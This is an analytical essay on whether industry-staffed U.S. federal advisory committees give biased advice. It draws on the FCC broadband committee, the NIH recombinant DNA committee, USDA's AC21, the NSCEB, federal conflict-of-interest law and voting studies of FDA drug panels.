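By the center's count, "business-friendly" members held more than three-quarters of the seats. They included representatives of AT&T, Comcast, Sprint and Crown Castle, the country's largest owner of wireless infrastructure. The label covers more than company employees, and the committee also had scholars from free-market research groups. But one telecommunications executive on the committee, who asked not to be named, called it "stacked towards private enterprise".

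The FCC appointed additional people, mostly from the industry, to the committee's four working groups. One group was assigned to write a model code for cities to adopt. Gary Carter, who ran Santa Monica's city-owned internet network and had failed to get a seat on the main committee, found that only three of that group's 24 members came from local government.

Pai defended the membership as diverse, but most of his examples were different kinds of telecommunications companies, such as cable, wireless and satellite. He said he wished he could accommodate everybody. At the committee's July meeting, his legal adviser Nick Degani said the FCC had not wanted members from a municipality "that needs a blueprint" because such a place could not help to design one.

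Degani had a point about towns that had never dealt with the new equipment, but that was a poor reason to pass over Carter, whose city had run its own network for years. Degani also overlooked what cities knew better than the companies, such as where digging would block traffic and what it cost to maintain the property the equipment stood on. The city manager of Hot Springs, Arkansas, whom the FCC had also turned down, said there might be a way to streamline the rules but doubted that a committee with so few local officials would find a helpful one.

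The balance rule offered these officials little help. Under Silberman's approach, a court would not have heard their complaint. Under Friedman's, three government members would have been enough to defeat it, because industry was not the only group represented. The Fifth Circuit might have considered the seat count as evidence of bias, but would then have given the FCC considerable discretion. Walters's test would have helped the officials most, because a judge could have checked whether the committee had dealt with their concerns about safety, fees and clutter.

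Of the four questions, the seat count bears most directly on whether the advice was likely to depart from what members' companies wanted. The FCC had asked the committee how to speed up construction and remove state and local barriers to it, which the companies were also asking for. David Guttenberg, an Alaska state legislator whom the FCC had turned down, challenged a reporter to find him a telecommunications member who would sign a plan "telling their business to do something they don't want to do". David Don, a Comcast vice president, warned the committee that it was leaving out the groups it wanted to adopt its codes, but his concern was whether the plan would work, which was consistent with Comcast's interests.

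There was little disinterested expertise on either side. Industry members described permit delays of six months and a telephone company that had spent $700,000 on reviews before it could expand its network. Those examples may have been accurate, but they may not have been typical. Local officials also had interests at stake, since cities collect the fees and more than 500 of them ran broadband networks, some of which sold service to businesses. Not all the academics were at a distance from the industry either. The law professor Christopher Yoo served on the academic advisory board of a foundation that had received money from telecommunications trade groups for years. Independent figures on how long permits took and what the equipment cost cities would have been more useful than further testimony from either side.

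The model codes were to be voluntary for cities, but the FCC could write them into binding rules. Such rules would be weak evidence that the committee had changed policy, because Pai already saw local regulations as barriers before he picked the members.

The results are also hard to credit to the committee. Permit offices from Long Island to Seattle were already flooded with applications in 2017, so companies would have installed a great deal of 5G equipment without new rules. A fair assessment would count only the construction that easier permits made possible and weigh it against what cities and their residents lost.

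## Adding members without a stake: genetic engineering committees

The broadband committee's critics wanted more seats for cities, which had a financial stake in the permit rules. An agency can also appoint people with no stake in the outcome. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried this in 1978 with its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised on the safety of splicing together genes from different organisms.

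The RAC is a useful comparison, although it was not industry-staffed and the research it oversaw depended largely on federal grants. Its first members were mostly scientists, who were writing rules for work that they or their colleagues wanted to do, much as company engineers advise on rules for their own products.

### Scientists write their own rules

In 1974 a small group of American molecular biologists called for a worldwide halt to gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to replace the halt with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous would need stronger physical barriers and altered organisms less able to survive outside the laboratory. The RAC turned this plan into detailed guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service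 (1982), and NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued them in June 1976. The danger was a guess, and some years later Talbot, an official at one of NIH's institutes, wrote that the risks "remain hypothetical".

At a public hearing on the draft, Roy Curtiss, a prominent scientist in the field, pointed out that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules, and he urged NIH to consult other groups in society. Other critics worried that the guidelines would not cover privately funded research. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, NIH went ahead with roughly what its experts had recommended.

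However, self-interest doesn't explain those first rules well. In his memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar scheme "severely limited experimentation", which made it harder to learn what the risks were. The scientists had slowed their own work before the committee had any public members. They may have had a longer-term interest in caution, since setting strict rules themselves gave Congress less reason to impose others.

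### What public members changed

By 1977 Congress and some cities were asking whether a committee of scientists and a small NIH staff could oversee such a fast-growing field. Joseph Califano, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, ordered NIH to add several non-scientists, and the enlarged committee took shape in late 1978. Paul Berg, who had organized the Asilomar conference, and other scientists protested. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laypeople would not understand the science.

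Before then, the committee had relied on a second, more broadly based group, the NIH director's own advisory committee, for views from outside science. It had also met in public and published large volumes of records from its early days, so the new members were not the source of its openness.

The new members probably made the committee more acceptable. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on it, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people came to see the enlarged committee as representing the range of public opinion. Congress had seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency, but it left the RAC in charge.

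NIH then loosened the rules, slowly at first. In early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, complained that NIH was relaxing them too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulator. Further delays followed in 1980, but NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 local institutions were handling what little oversight remained.

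Researchers were gaining experience with the technique during this period, and *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the looser rules to a better understanding of the risks. The best evidence for this explanation is that other industrialized countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, even though Califano's order had not affected their committees. LeRoy Walters also points to the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear process for revision, so any proposal to change them could look like a violation. Public members may have had some effect on the pace. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that they sped up deregulation, the opposite of what Berg might have expected, but this record can be explained without such an effect.

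The non-scientists' influence is easier to see in what NIH kept. In 1980 and 1981, some of the Asilomar organizers backed proposals to abolish the RAC and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chair, former congressman Ray Thornton, loosened the rules further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public. Thornton was one of the non-scientists, but Fredrickson took the same position, so the RAC might also have survived with a scientist as chair.

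The early RAC does well on the first and third of the four questions. Its advice slowed work in its members' own field, and NIH adopted the guidelines and could cut off the grants of researchers who broke them. It is harder to tell whether disinterested experts agreed, because almost everyone who understood the technique also used it, and nobody had good data on the hazard.

*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982. But if there was never any danger, the work would have been just as safe under looser rules. LeRoy Walters, who is not a neutral judge, estimates that the precautions caused a delay of two or three years at most. He defends them because scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and the precautions should be judged by what was known then.

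### When companies and patients arrived

In 1980 the RAC also began to review large-scale production plans from companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly, which submitted them voluntarily because they had no NIH grants to lose. For the first time, members had to decide whether to close meetings to protect trade secrets, which made it harder to maintain the openness that had helped the committee win trust.

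The committee later began publicly reviewing experiments that put new genes into patients, while the Food and Drug Administration reviewed them behind closed doors. In 1988 the RAC split over one such proposal, and NIH director James Wyngaarden refused to act without a unanimous vote. The researchers supplied more data and won approval in December by 13 votes to none, with one abstention, according to *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. A minority had forced them to produce more evidence, though the doubters may not have been the public members. As experience with gene therapy grew, the case for reviewing every experiment weakened, and in 2016 NIH let local review boards decide which ones needed RAC review, as *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes.

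### Farmers, seed companies and stray genes

Pollen and seed from genetically engineered crops can end up in a neighbor's organic or specialty crop, and the neighbor may lose a premium price if a buyer's test finds the engineered genes. Farm Progress (2012) reported that Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack had revived the department's Advisory Committee on Biotechnology and 21st Century Agriculture (AC21) in 2011 to consider whether such farmers should receive compensation.

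AC21's *Enhancing Coexistence* (2012) lists 23 members. At least fifteen were farmers or worked for or represented farm, seed or food businesses, so the committee was industry-staffed if "industry" means all of agriculture. But their interests conflicted. DuPont, Arcadia Biosciences and the heads of the national corn and soybean associations had seats, and so did the Organic Trade Association and the organic cooperative Organic Valley. The members with the least obvious stake included a dean, a retired dean, an engineering professor and Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which had called federal advisory committees "Broken" three years earlier.

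The dean, Russell Redding, chaired the committee and wrote the first draft of its report with the department's designated federal officer. The members had considered three ways to compensate farmers:

- a fund, which seed developers, farmers or the whole food chain might pay into;
- crop insurance, with a public subsidy and premiums from farmers who chose to buy it;
- a pool in which the farmers at risk would insure one another.

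Some members preferred the fund because it would be the simplest to run. Many others thought it would spread the burden unfairly and imply that engineered crops were unsafe. The committee settled on crop insurance, but only if the department first collected data on farmers' losses and the secretary decided the data justified it. The department would then test the insurance in regions where losses had occurred. A farmer would have to buy the insurance before planting, follow suitable growing practices, have a reasonable contract and document a financial loss. Neighbors who agreed on a plan to keep their crops apart could get cheaper insurance.

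Twenty-two members joined the consensus, though several were unhappy with it. Charles Benbrook, chief scientist of The Organic Center, complained that the report gave the companies that develop engineered seed an "essentially free pass". He wrote that taxpayers already covered between half and three-quarters of the cost of crop insurance, so they would bear most of the cost of a problem those companies had caused.

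Isaura Andaluz, who ran the New Mexico organization Cuatro Puertas, was the only member to refuse. She argued that farmers would never report stray genes because the genes were patented and the owners might sue. She also objected that the report ignored what farmers spent to keep their crops clean. The day after the committee submitted its report, the National Organic Coalition complained that the farmers who suffered the contamination would have to pay for their own insurance (Center for Food Safety, *National Organic Coalition Condemns Misguided USDA Advisory Committee's Biotechnology Report and Recommendations*, 2012).

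Angela Olsen, a lawyer at DuPont, replied to such criticism in her own comments. She wrote that the committee had found no data on actual losses and that none of the organic growers who addressed it had asked for compensation. She was right that the members lacked loss figures, although they had seen tests in which some shipments exceeded their contracts' limits for engineered material. But the report acknowledged that farmers might be reluctant to reveal that their crops had failed a buyer's test, and its definition of losses excluded the cost of prevention. There was therefore good reason to collect data before concluding that few farmers were losing money.

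Olsen also opposed the committee's proposal that the department gather seed companies' figures on engineered genes in conventional seed, which would help show how much of the problem came from the seed farmers bought. She called this an "unprecedented national program" and questioned its purpose. The business panels of the 1960s, which had no critics among their members, had made similar arguments against the inventory of factory waste. The clearest sign that AC21's mixed membership changed its advice is that the committee recommended collecting the figures despite Olsen's objection, which appeared as a signed comment.

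Adding members without a stake did less to change who would pay. The proposal spared seed developers, as they would have wished, and members sympathetic to them apparently limited what could pass. Olsen wrote that most members opposed compensation of any kind. Benbrook, from the other side, recalled that insurance was the only form a majority might endorse. Laura Batcha of the Organic Trade Association wrote that the department's insurance agency had told the committee that crop insurance did not suit a man-made and inevitable problem. If her account is correct, the committee chose a remedy that the agency, the closest thing to a disinterested expert, had advised against.

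The report required little of the department in the short run, because compensation had to wait for loss data, then for the secretary's judgment and possibly for new legislation. *AC21 Wants USDA to Investigate Crop Insurance for Genetic Harm* (Food Safety News, 2012) quotes a statement in which the department described the report as a response to its question about what compensation, "if any", would be appropriate. The department could accept the advice and never pay a farmer, and without loss data nobody could tell how many farmers that would hurt.

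### A commission with legislators on it

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) includes members of Congress, who can help turn its advice into law. Congress created it through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022 as an independent commission in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Four of its eleven commissioners are sitting legislators: Senators Todd Young (the chair) and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The others include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

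The commission describes its outside members as experts from industry, academia and government, which means that people from companies cannot hold a majority. It is harder to tell how many of them have money in biotechnology. A slide in a presentation of NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* to a National Academies committee listed the commissioners' names but not their employers or investments.

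The full report, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), warned that China was close to dominating the field and that the United States had about three years to respond. It mainly recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years to attract private capital. It also urged Congress to exempt familiar products from unnecessary regulation, create an investment fund for startups and build a network of factories where companies could scale up new products. Biotechnology companies stood to benefit from these proposals, and their trade association welcomed the report (Bio.News, *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness*).

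One recommendation would cost some of them money. The commission wanted to bar companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers. It cited a 2024 industry survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on contractors based in China for some of their manufacturing. So the advice was inconvenient for many drug makers, though it would help American manufacturers that compete with those contractors.

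The report had general support from outside the commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) endorsed it and its 49 recommendations, but this endorsement was not an independent test of the claim that China was about to pull ahead. In a later poll, which the commission publicized, respondents saw China as the clear leader in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains, while the United States still led in innovation. The poll fits the commission's milder statement that the country was falling behind "in key areas" better than its warning of a defeat the country might never recover from.

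Congress has acted on much of the advice. By the commission's own count, as of June 1, 2026, the president had signed 26 provisions that reflected its recommendations in full or in part (NSCEB, 2026). Those counted "in part" could include provisions that adopted little of a recommendation. The law firm Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE* (2025) traced that year's military biotechnology provisions, including an order to create a Biotechnology Management Office at the Defense Department, to the commission's report.

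The same act restricted federal contracts and grants involving Chinese biotechnology suppliers that the government considers a concern. The commission deserves less credit for these restrictions. According to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026), an earlier version had failed in the previous Congress, which ended before the commission issued its final report.

The commissioners in Congress could turn their recommendations into bills themselves. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* reported that Young introduced a bill to carry out key recommendations. He and Padilla later sponsored another to give researchers a single point of access to biological data. All four sponsored a plan to catalog the genes of plants, animals and microbes on public land, which Eli Lilly, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and several scientific societies endorsed.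 Seats for legislators evidently help advice become law, but they do not make it more independent, and a lawmaker who helped write a recommendation is poorly placed to judge it skeptically.

More provisions were pending in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is too early to judge the results of the enacted measures. Within a few years it should be possible to count the factories built and the Chinese contracts ended, but it will be much harder to show that the United States would have lost its lead without the measures.

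## Which members conflict-of-interest rules cover

Conflict-of-interest law covers advisers appointed as special government employees but not those appointed as representatives, so whether the government finds out about an adviser's investments depends mainly on the type of appointment. Special government employees are temporary federal employees who give the government their own best judgment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2026). The department expects representatives to "represent a particular bias".

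Special government employees, paid or unpaid, must file a financial report and attend ethics training before they take part in a committee's deliberations, and again every year. Representatives don't have to do either. The department expects them not to misuse government resources, confidential information or their connection with the government, but they are otherwise "not subject to any ethics rules". The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which issues ethics guidance for the whole executive branch, made the same distinction in *Appointment to Advisory Committee as "Representative" versus SGE* (2003).

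Most special government employees file a confidential form. It covers sources of income and assets, including those of a spouse and dependent children, but not dollar amounts, according to *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office). Ethics officials can use the form to spot a conflict, but outsiders cannot see it to check whether a member stood to gain from a committee's advice.

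Congress created the special government employee in 1962 because the rules for full-time staff had made it hard to hire outside experts for occasional work. Officials developed the representative category in guidance at about the same time. They saw little point in screening representatives for bias when their role was to express it. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), an ACUS paper, started from the hypothesis that the system had grown out of three sets of laws, on committees, conflicts of interest and federal personnel. Congress had not written any of them specifically to set conflict standards for outside advisers.

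### What the criminal statute forbids

The main restriction, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal employees, including special government employees, to take a substantial part in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also covers the financial interests of an employee's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer, and of any company with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

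OGE's regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208*, 2009) define a particular matter as one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group such as an industry. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer does not. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, although the size of the gain or loss makes no difference.

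This definition probably leaves out much of what a committee on a new technology discusses. Members could debate a broad national strategy without section 208 applying, but it would apply if they discussed rules for a single industry.

A member with a conflict normally has to stay out of the matter (recusal) or sell the asset that causes the conflict. Recusal doesn't usually require a written statement, so there may be no record of why a member missed a discussion.

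OGE has exempted some interests from the ban. Under the 2009 edition of the regulations, a member could work on an industry-wide rule while holding up to $25,000 of publicly traded stock in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. Those limits included stock owned by a spouse or minor children.

The exemption for members' jobs is more important for industry-staffed committees. Special government employees on federal advisory committees may take part in industry-wide matters that affect their employers, unless the matter affects the employer differently from the rest of the industry. For example, a drug company's chemist could help develop standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company was working on such a vaccine. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, it also does not cover independent contractors, including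 some consultants. The exemption has no dollar limit, so a member can keep a large salary from a company that the advice would affect but may have to sell a much smaller amount of the company's stock.

When no exemption applies, the official who appointed the member can issue a waiver. Any federal employee can get one if the official finds that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Advisory committee members can also get one, even for a large conflict, if the official certifies that the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. In making that judgment, the official may consider how hard it would be to find an equally qualified person without a conflict.

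The official must put any waiver in writing before the member acts. The agency must give a copy to anyone who asks, though it may withhold some details. Because the financial reports are confidential, a waiver may be the only public document that describes a member's conflict.

### One executive, two appointments

Suppose the Commerce Department wants a vice president of a chip company to join a panel that will discuss export rules for advanced chips. She owns $40,000 of her employer's publicly traded stock.

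If the department appoints her as a special government employee, she must first file the confidential form, which will show that she owns the stock but not how much. A rule for all makers of advanced chips is a particular matter because it focuses on one industry. Her job does not disqualify her, since the rule would affect her employer along with its competitors, but her $40,000 of stock does because it exceeds the $25,000 limit. She can stay out of the discussion, sell at least $15,000 of the stock or ask for a waiver.

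Now suppose the panel considers whether her company should get a license to sell chips to a particular foreign customer. That matter involves a specific company, so the exemption for her job no longer applies. She must leave the discussion unless she has a waiver, even if she has sold all her stock.

A harder case would be a rule covering just the fastest chips, which only her company and one rival make. The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example involving a similar exemption, for federal employees on leave from universities. An employee could not help develop a grant program for jet propulsion research if his university was one of only two or three likely to win a grant, even though any university could apply. By the same reasoning, the chip rule might affect the vice president's employer differently from the rest of the industry, in which case she would have to step aside. Ethics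 officials may face this problem often with new technologies, because only a few companies may be able to make the most advanced products.

If the department instead appoints her to represent the semiconductor industry, section 208 does not apply to her. She files no financial report, keeps her stock and can advise on both the rule and the license. The department could still set its own conditions. In 2004, for example, the Energy Department told representatives in their appointment letters to stay out of matters that would directly affect their companies or investments. But it did not ask what those investments were, so it relied on members to identify their own conflicts.

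The vice president can advise on industry-wide rules while working for a company they affect, whether the department appoints her as a representative or a special government employee. The main practical difference is what happens to her stock. As a representative, she would at least be advising openly on behalf of her industry, whereas a special government employee is supposed to give independent advice. The representative label is more misleading when an agency gives it to someone it chose as an impartial expert.

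### Experts appointed as representatives

A 2004 Government Accountability Office review of nine departments and agencies found that Agriculture, Energy and Interior had for years appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when the departments wanted independent advice. Some members officially represented a field such as biology or toxicology. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Health and Human Services and NASA appointed special government employees to committees doing similar work.

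One of the committees GAO examined was the food microbiology committee that Public Citizen had challenged in court in the 1980s. Its charter called for impartial scientific advice, but all its members were representatives. Another was Interior's committee on earthquake research. When the question of their role came up at the first meeting, in 2001, members learned that they were there to advise the government rather than speak for outside groups. That is the job of a special government employee, but Interior did not decide to change their status until January 2004, during GAO's review.

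GAO did not judge whether any member had a conflict of interest. Its evidence shows that the departments had not checked for conflicts, but it does not show that the committees gave biased advice. Agriculture did ask representatives about their employment and sources of income above $10,000, but not about their stock.

Officials at the three departments said the practice was long-standing. GAO partly blamed OGE's 1982 guidance, which allowed a representative to speak for any "recognizable group of persons", a phrase an agency could take to include biologists. OGE replied that its guidance was fine and that agencies were disregarding it. In a 2002 study of seven agencies, OGE staff had found that four appointed all or nearly all members as representatives, and worried that they might be doing so to avoid financial disclosure.

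Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA also found the guidance ambiguous, which supports GAO's explanation. But if confusion had been the only problem, clearer guidance should have solved it.

That July, OGE's acting director, Marilyn Glynn, sent agencies a clarification, *SGEs and Representatives on Federal Advisory Committees* (Glynn 2004), telling them not to appoint people as representatives purely because of their expertise. She wrote that neither the word "representative" in the law that created a committee nor a recommendation from an outside group determined whether a member was a representative. She repeated the concern that some agencies were using the label mainly to avoid financial disclosure, and told them to correct any such appointments immediately. OGE issued more guidance in August 2005, and that year GSA began recording each member's status in its public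 database.

Robin Nazzaro of GAO testified to a House subcommittee in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008) that the three departments had continued the practice through fiscal 2007. She did not name them, but said that one still appointed mainly representatives to its scientific committees and another had reduced their number but still used them for most seats. The third had largely switched to special government employees in 2006, but in 2007 it created two committees with representatives who might have been better appointed as special government employees. For some committees, the database listed members as representing the committee itself.

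Across the government, special government employees rose from about 28 percent of committee members in 2005 to about 32 percent in 2007, while representatives fell from just over 17 percent to about 16 percent. Many of the remaining members reviewed grant applications or already worked for the government. These figures don't show how many representatives were really independent experts. The GSA official overseeing committees told GAO that it was not clear whether the problem had been fixed. He said GSA could suggest, but not order, changes to an agency's appointments, and that agencies might ignore the guidance because "it is not in the law".

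GAO had also recommended that representatives at least receive ethics training and say whether anything, such as investments or patents, might cast doubt on their role. OGE said it had no power to set rules of conduct for people who were not government employees, and GSA left ethics matters to OGE, so neither acted on the recommendation.

### New titles for the same members

The most detailed account of what happened next is *Twisted Advice*, a 2009 report by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group that used it to call for stricter legislation. Stade, who wrote the report, found that representatives were the majority on 16 of the Energy Department's 17 committees in 2005, but on only 7 of 19 by 2008. On nine committees, however, the department had simply given the original representatives a new title.

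One of these was the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee. Six of its twelve members were representatives before 2006 and special government employees afterward. They included Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, the committee's only environmentalist. John Bogar, the official in charge of the committee, said the department had ordered intensive screening for conflicts after GAO's 2004 report. He said Fertel had stayed out of some discussions that might affect his employer, but that other members with conflicts had not received waivers.

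A new title can make a difference because it can subject members to financial disclosure and criminal conflict-of-interest law. Fertel's recusals suggest that the change had some effect on this committee. But the new title did not make any member less attached to an employer or a cause, and the department could now present their advice as independent.

Stade also found that 12 of the 19 Energy Department committees had at least one special government employee with a financial interest in the issues under discussion, and that the department had issued no waivers for them. An ExxonMobil manager served on a climate science committee, and a Monsanto vice president served on one for biological and environmental research. Stade treated the missing waivers as violations, but some probably were not, since a member needs no waiver for a broad policy discussion or for an industry-wide matter in which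 the member's only financial interest is through an employer. She also acknowledged that she might have missed other conflicts. Her count is better evidence that industry employees served as independent advisers than that the department broke the law.

Her examples from other departments show how loosely officials used the representative label. The Agriculture Department appointed Katrina Heinze of General Mills to represent consumers on the National Organic Standards Board. Heinze resigned after consumer groups protested, and the department later appointed her to represent scientists.

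The right label was less clear for members of Interior's committee on wind turbines and wildlife. Nineteen of its twenty members were representatives, including five from wind energy companies and five from environmental groups. Stade thought the committee should have consisted of independent scientists, because its charter asked for scientific tools to assess the danger to wildlife. But the committee also had to recommend how to avoid harming wildlife. Its recommendations could impose costs on wind companies, and both the companies and conservationists had a reasonable claim to be heard. Separate panels might have worked better, one to estimate how many birds and bats the turbines would kill and another to discuss what companies should do about it.

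A financial tie doesn't always determine what a member says. Scientists from BP and ConocoPhillips served as special government employees on an Interior panel about industrial development on Alaska's North Slope. Environmentalists on the panel told Stade that the company scientists had not pushed it toward obviously industry-friendly recommendations, and blamed the department's own politics for how little the panel accomplished.

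### Appointments in 2026

The Commerce Department still uses both kinds of appointment. In a February 2026 briefing, it told special government employees that conflicts under section 208 "frequently arise" because the government often wants their advice on the subjects they work on. In July the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) filed a new charter for its trade advisory committee on aerospace. Under the charter, members represent the aerospace and defense equipment industries and are "therefore, not Special Government Employees".

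The "representative" label fits this committee because the government wants to know what the industry thinks about trade. But its members also see confidential trade information, and the department warns representatives that they could face criminal charges for misusing some kinds of confidential information. A member who owns a lot of stock in an aircraft manufacturer can see that information and advise on the negotiations without having to disclose the stock to the department's ethics lawyers.

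## What conflict-of-interest rules changed on drug and device panels

Most voting members of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees are physicians and researchers, and the industry representative on the drug committees has no vote. The committees are therefore not industry-staffed, but they still provide the best measurements of how financial ties affect advice, because members vote in public on individual products and many have disclosed payments from the companies concerned.

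The main voting studies cover drug panels, but the same conflict-of-interest law applies to FDA's device and vaccine panels because their members also generally serve as special government employees. FDA usually agrees with its advisers. When they disagreed between 2010 and 2021, FDA favored approval more often than the advisers did, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

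### The painkiller vote of 2005

In February 2005, the FDA asked 32 advisers about the related painkillers Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra. Merck had pulled Vioxx from the market the previous September. The panel concluded that all three drugs carried serious risks of heart attack and stroke, as Lenzer (2005) reported in *FDA advisers warn*. It recommended prominent warnings on their labels but did not recommend taking them off the market.

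Ten of the 32 members of the FDA's advisory committee on COX-2 inhibitors had recently worked for Merck, for Pfizer (which made Celebrex and Bextra) or for Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug. The full committee voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return, and the ten voted 9 to 1 in favor each time. Without them, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 to keep Vioxx off the market, according to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* Celebrex would still have had a majority. Across the three drugs, the ten cast 28 of their 30 votes in favor, compared with 37 of 66 for the other members, according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

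Some panelists had another explanation. The panel included members of the standing committees on arthritis and on drug safety. The arthritis members voted 7 to 0 for Bextra and 6 to 1 for Vioxx, while the safety members voted 7 to 2 against Bextra and split 5 to 5 on Vioxx. John Farrar, one of the ten with company ties, thought the real division was between "physicians who deal with patients" and those who work mainly on safety (California Healthline, *Grassley Requests Information on FDA's COX-2 Inhibitor Panel's Financial Ties to Industry*).

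Farrar had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. Drug companies have good reason to hire the specialists who treat the disease, so those specialists may be more likely to have company ties. The recount also leaves ten seats empty, and if FDA had filled them with arthritis specialists who had no company ties, both drugs might still have won. The members with ties supplied the deciding votes, but it is unclear whether they would have voted differently without them.

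### Larger samples

For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 meetings of drug committees from 2001 through 2004. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, which had sued over the food safety committee. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 percent of members' appearances ended in recusal.

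At 76 of the meetings, the panel took a yes-or-no vote that the researchers could analyze. When they removed the votes of everyone with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor, the margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8. It stayed the same at 4, and the remaining meetings had nobody to remove. Removing these votes did not change whether any drug won or lost.

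Part of the difference between the figures of 31 and 8 is arithmetic, so not all of it is evidence that tied members leaned toward approval. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of the supporters have ties, removing them cuts the margin by three even though they voted like everyone else. Up to half of the votes in these comparisons were unanimously in favor.

The team's better test compared members with and without ties at the same meeting and left out unanimous votes. Members with any tie were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug. Oddly, the effect was clearest for members with ties to a competitor, who were 20 percent more likely to support the drug. The team could test ties to the drug's own maker at only 11 meetings, too few for a clear answer.

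Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company, even a competitor that might benefit if the drug failed, may be a sign of a generally favorable attitude toward the industry. If so, replacing a member might change the vote, but taking away the member's consulting fee would not.

Disclosure rules introduced in 2002 led members to disclose far more detail, but had little effect on how many had conflicts or how many FDA excluded. FDA's supporters praised the study as proof that the rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, but the study doesn't support that. The painkiller vote, in which removing members with conflicts would have changed the result, took place just after the study period.

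### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011. This allowed her to separate members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from those also tied to its competitors.

Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds.

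Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability they describe. *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The New York Times, 2014) reports the same results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63 percent for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84 percent for those who served only on the sponsor's advisory boards.

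Earlier studies had missed this pattern. One was a 2009 analysis that ERG, a contractor, carried out for FDA using votes from 2001 through 2008. Neither it nor a smaller study before it found a statistically significant link between ties and votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*

Consulting for several companies may make a member less dependent on any one of them. Members who do so may also be the most sought-after experts, who might be harder to sway anyway. The advisory-board result has a similar problem, because a company is likely to invite physicians who already think well of its drug. Some of the gap between 52 and 84 percent may therefore reflect opinions that members held before the company paid them.

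An employee's tie to one company is even stronger, so Pham-Kanter's result is relevant to industry-staffed committees. But she did not study employees, and those committees discuss rules for a whole industry more often than they discuss a single company's product.

### How a tie can matter without changing the result

Suppose an eleven-member panel includes one member with ties only to the sponsor. She has a 63 percent chance of voting for the drug, compared with 52 percent if she had no ties. Her vote decides the result only if the other ten members split 5 to 5.

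If each of the other ten members independently has a 52 percent chance of voting yes, they will split evenly about 24.4 percent of the time. The eleventh member's vote decides the majority only when that happens. Her financial ties add 11 percentage points to her chance of voting yes, so they add about 2.7 points (24.4 percent of 11) to the drug's chance of winning a majority.

On a real panel with one member who has industry ties, the effect would often be smaller still, because members look at the same data and tend to agree. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues analyzed, 34 were unanimous. Several members with ties can have a larger effect, especially in a close vote, as the painkiller panel showed.

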